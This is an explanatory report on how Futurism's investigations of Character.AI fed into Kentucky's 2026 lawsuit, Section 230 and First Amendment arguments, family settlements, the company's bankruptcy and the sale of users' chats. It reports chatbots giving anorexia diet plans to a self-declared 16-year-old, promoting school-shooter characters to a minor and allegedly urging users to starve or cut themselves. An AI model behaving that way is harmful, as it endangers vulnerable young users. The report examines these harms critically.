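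Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive". The company could fairly object that the teenage model and the ban on open-ended chat were meant to prevent harm before anyone reported it. But the criticism holds up well for the catalogue of characters. Deleting what a reporter flags is right, but by January 2025 the company knew which killers' names to look for, and 14 months later an ordinary search still found characters with those names. The company did not immediately respond when Futurism asked what was preventing it from removing them.

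## How were the reports used by regulators and in court?

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, made the clearest official use of Futurism's reporting. On 8 January 2026 he sued Character Technologies and its two founders, citing the eating-disorder story as evidence that the company's filters did not work. He did not cite the school-shooter story. There is no reported ruling on his allegations, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

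### The Kentucky complaint

*Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by O'Melveny lawyers for Bloomberg Government, calls Kentucky's suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has five counts. Three concern children's data and privacy, and one seeks to recover the company's profits. Futurism's story is most relevant to the remaining count, which alleges unfair and deceptive practices under the state's Consumer Protection Act. The penalty can reach $2,000 for each wilful violation.

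A deception claim depends on whether what a company sold matched what it told consumers. In principle, Kentucky could therefore win this claim without proving that a character made any particular child ill, which test accounts could not have shown.

By early 2024, Character.AI said on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others" and promised not to allow content that glorified self-harm. Paragraph 96 of Kentucky's complaint contrasts these promises with the conversation Futurism had with the chatbot "4n4 Coach" from an account with a stated age of 16. Kentucky argued that the filters were "clearly ineffectual and reactive rather than preventive". In the next paragraph, it alleged that the company had misrepresented the product's safety by selling it without meaningful warnings.

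The comparison works well because the company made its promises months before the test, and the promises and the test covered the same kind of content. Futurism's article also supports the word "reactive", since the company removed "4n4 Coach" and "Ana" only after the reporters flagged them. The company could answer that banning certain content sets a rule for users and doesn't guarantee that nobody will break it.

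Some of the other statements Kentucky listed are weaker. In October 2025 the chief executive spoke of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet", which a court might dismiss as ordinary boasting. But he said it almost a year after Futurism told the company about the coaches, which could help Kentucky argue that the company knew its assurances were misleading.

Kentucky's summary of the article is mostly accurate, and the account's age, the diet and the exercise regime all match. However, Kentucky described the coach as "one of many with tens of thousands of user interactions", while Futurism reported just over 13,900 chats. The wording may be loose rather than false, because one chat can contain many messages and Kentucky may have meant the characters' combined total. Most readers would still think this coach was more popular than Futurism reported.

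Kentucky also alleged that a warning notice appeared only after the harmful replies and did not stop the conversation. A late warning would suggest that the system had detected a problem and let the chat continue. Futurism doesn't mention such a notice in the text of its article, but a screenshot might have shown one. Kentucky's lawyers may also have been thinking of Futurism's October 2024 story on suicide-themed characters, in which a notice appeared in some chats and the reporters could ignore it.

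Kentucky's complaint also cites a March 2025 story by Harrison Dupré, who reported that teenagers could stop their parents from receiving the weekly activity report by changing the email address on their account. The state used this to argue that the company's later safety measures were also weak.

Paragraph 108 may also refer to her work. It describes an email of 20 January 2025 in which a reporter raised a marketing email she had received from the company, but the public version blacks out the rest. Two weeks later, Futurism published a story about the company promoting a school-shooting character to a 14-year-old's account. The date and subject fit, so this is probably the same episode, but Kentucky named neither the reporter nor the outlet.

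The footnotes in Kentucky's complaint don't cite the December 2024 story about school shooters. Kentucky could have used that story in the same way, because the complaint lists bans on promoting violent extremism and on impersonation among the company's promises.

A news story cited in a complaint supports an allegation but doesn't prove it. At trial, Kentucky would probably need the transcripts, someone to vouch for them, or the company's own records. It had already obtained some company documents, but a confidentiality agreement required it to redact what it took from them. Futurism's chat was therefore, for nine months, the most detailed example of eating-disorder advice in the public version of the complaint.

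Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. It describes a chatbot that insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). Kentucky alleges that this and several similar exchanges took place in 2025, after the company introduced its first protections for teenagers.

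These chats may be closer to ordinary use than Futurism's tests, but Horwitz reports that the circumstances behind them are unclear. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children but doesn't give every user's age. Futurism's tests are easier to interpret because the reporters explained who was typing and what age they had given.

### Did families, senators or other states rely on the reports?

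Megan Garcia sued over her son's death on 22 October 2024, before either story appeared, so her original complaint can't have cited them. Two Texas families sued on 9 December, two weeks after the eating-disorder story and about a week before the school-shooter story, so only the first could have influenced their original complaint.

The Texas suit resembles Futurism's reporting in places, but the similarities are not evidence that the lawyers relied on it. The families alleged that a 17-year-old boy with autism had lost 20 pounds while using the service, and that a character had expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. But the weight loss was part of an alleged general decline, not the result of a diet from an anorexia coach, and the character was not modelled on a school shooter.

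Later lawsuits by families are less closely related to the two stories. The Kentucky Attorney General summarises three filed in Colorado and New York in September 2025. One concerned the suicide of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, and the others alleged that the service had exposed children to sexualised conversations.

Officials also wrote to the company or opened inquiries:

- In April 2025, Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch asked Character.AI and two other companion-chatbot companies about their safety practices.
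- In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies. According to Bloomberg Government, they alleged that chatbots were sexualising conversations with minors, making eating disorders seem normal and encouraging violence.
- In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.
- In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards from Character Technologies and other companies, and warned of possible civil and criminal liability.

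The August letter is the closest in subject to Futurism's stories. But it was addressed to several companies, and Common Sense Media and others had published their own tests by then, so the subject alone isn't enough to establish where the attorneys general got their information. Kentucky's footnote is much firmer evidence of Futurism's influence.

### Who is responsible for what a character writes?

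Section 230 is a US law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It doesn't protect information the service is responsible for creating, even "in part". Character.AI's characters are hard to classify because a user wrote the persona but the company's model generated the replies.

The Kentucky Attorney General argues that Section 230 does not protect the company because the case concerns the company's own conduct, including how it designed the product and what it said about safety. The state also argues that the chatbots' replies are the company's own content, because the company trains the model and controls its filters. Kentucky added that even if Section 230 did apply, a federal defence would not by itself move the case from state to federal court.

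Kentucky based its argument on the calorie limit and exercise plan from "4n4 Coach". The creator wrote the bot's greeting, but the model produced the limit and the plan. The company could respond that the model only carried out other people's instructions, since the creator asked for an anorexia coach and the user asked for a diet, but that defense seems weak for this bot.

Section 230 would probably be a stronger defence against claims based on much of the school-shooter story. The users who created those chatbots supplied the killers' names, the flattering descriptions and the photographs of murdered children. Leaving such a profile online is much like leaving up an offensive social media post, which the law usually protects. That may be one reason to build a case on the anorexia coaches instead, though Kentucky has not said so.

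When Character.AI recommended a killer's character on a 14-year-old's homepage, a user had written the profile, but the company's system had promoted it. US courts disagree about how to treat such recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the platform's own speech, while other courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing other people's content.

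When Character Technologies first asked the court to dismiss the Setzer case, it relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230. It argued that conversations with characters were speech that its users had a right to receive, and compared the suit with failed attempts to hold the makers of songs and games responsible for suicides.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims continue. She agreed that the company could defend its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

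The preliminary ruling was a setback for the company. Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and she did not decide that a chatbot's output can never be speech. A federal ruling in Florida also does not bind a state court in Kentucky.

Her distinction between the app and the ideas in it would apply differently to Futurism's examples. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design. A character that presents a Columbine killer as a gentle boyfriend is much closer to an idea, however offensive. Diet instructions for a self-declared 16-year-old could be either, depending on whether a court focuses on the words or on the lack of a safeguard. Kentucky's deception claim avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns the company's own statements about safety, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

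### The settlements and Google's position

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit. They also settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, without disclosing the terms. No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. The settlements don't show that the families' allegations were true.

A Google spokesman told Horwitz that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI. But Conway had allowed claims against Google to continue, based on allegations that it had supplied parts of the technology and knowingly assisted the startup. The settlement left those claims undecided.

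Kentucky sued both founders but not Google. It alleged that the founders knew Google had considered their earlier chatbots too risky to release.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed its unredacted complaint, though the timing doesn't show that the complaint caused the bankruptcy. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, the company blamed high costs and potential liability from lawsuits.

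Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that several states had begun investigating the company after Garcia's lawsuit and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They had tried and failed to agree on safety terms with the company before it went bankrupt, and only Kentucky had sued.

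The states used the notice to set out what they wanted from any buyer, but did not object to a sale. Bot Mutiny lists better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis and the removal of characters that claim to be doctors or therapists. None of these conditions specifically mentions anorexia coaches or school shooters. The states also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's ban on open-ended chats for minors because the ban was voluntary.

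The dispute then turned to users' data. In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its opening bidder, one day after that firm was incorporated. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the firm offered $10 million for the app and user data. The company wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that it name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

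On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* includes Kentucky among them. The states said the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states' main objections were that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling users. The states also cited the policy's statement that the company did not sell personal information for money. But Bot Mutiny notes that the policy did not rule out transferring data, which could weaken the states' argument for one of the privacy protections in bankruptcy law.

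The company held the auction on 1 December and said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million deal that includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

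The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the service, and that chats would transfer so users could keep their accounts. It also said that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s would transfer.

That last term would meet one of the states' central demands, but only for users the company knows are minors. The states believe the company wrongly recorded many minors as adults while it relied on self-declared ages, and those minors' chats could still go to the buyer.

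The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them around 31 December. Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January, so a buyer would face new rules in those states whatever conditions the court imposes.

The filing of the unredacted complaint on 7 October is the last reported step in Kentucky's own case. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, with an exception for states enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can probably still seek an injunction and a ruling on penalties, but it would have to collect any money from the company through the bankruptcy. The pause doesn't automatically cover the founders, who have not filed for bankruptcy in this case.

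The sale could make a court victory less useful. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Kentucky has asked for an injunction that would also bind the company's successors, but the terms of the sale may determine whether the state could enforce that injunction against the new owner.
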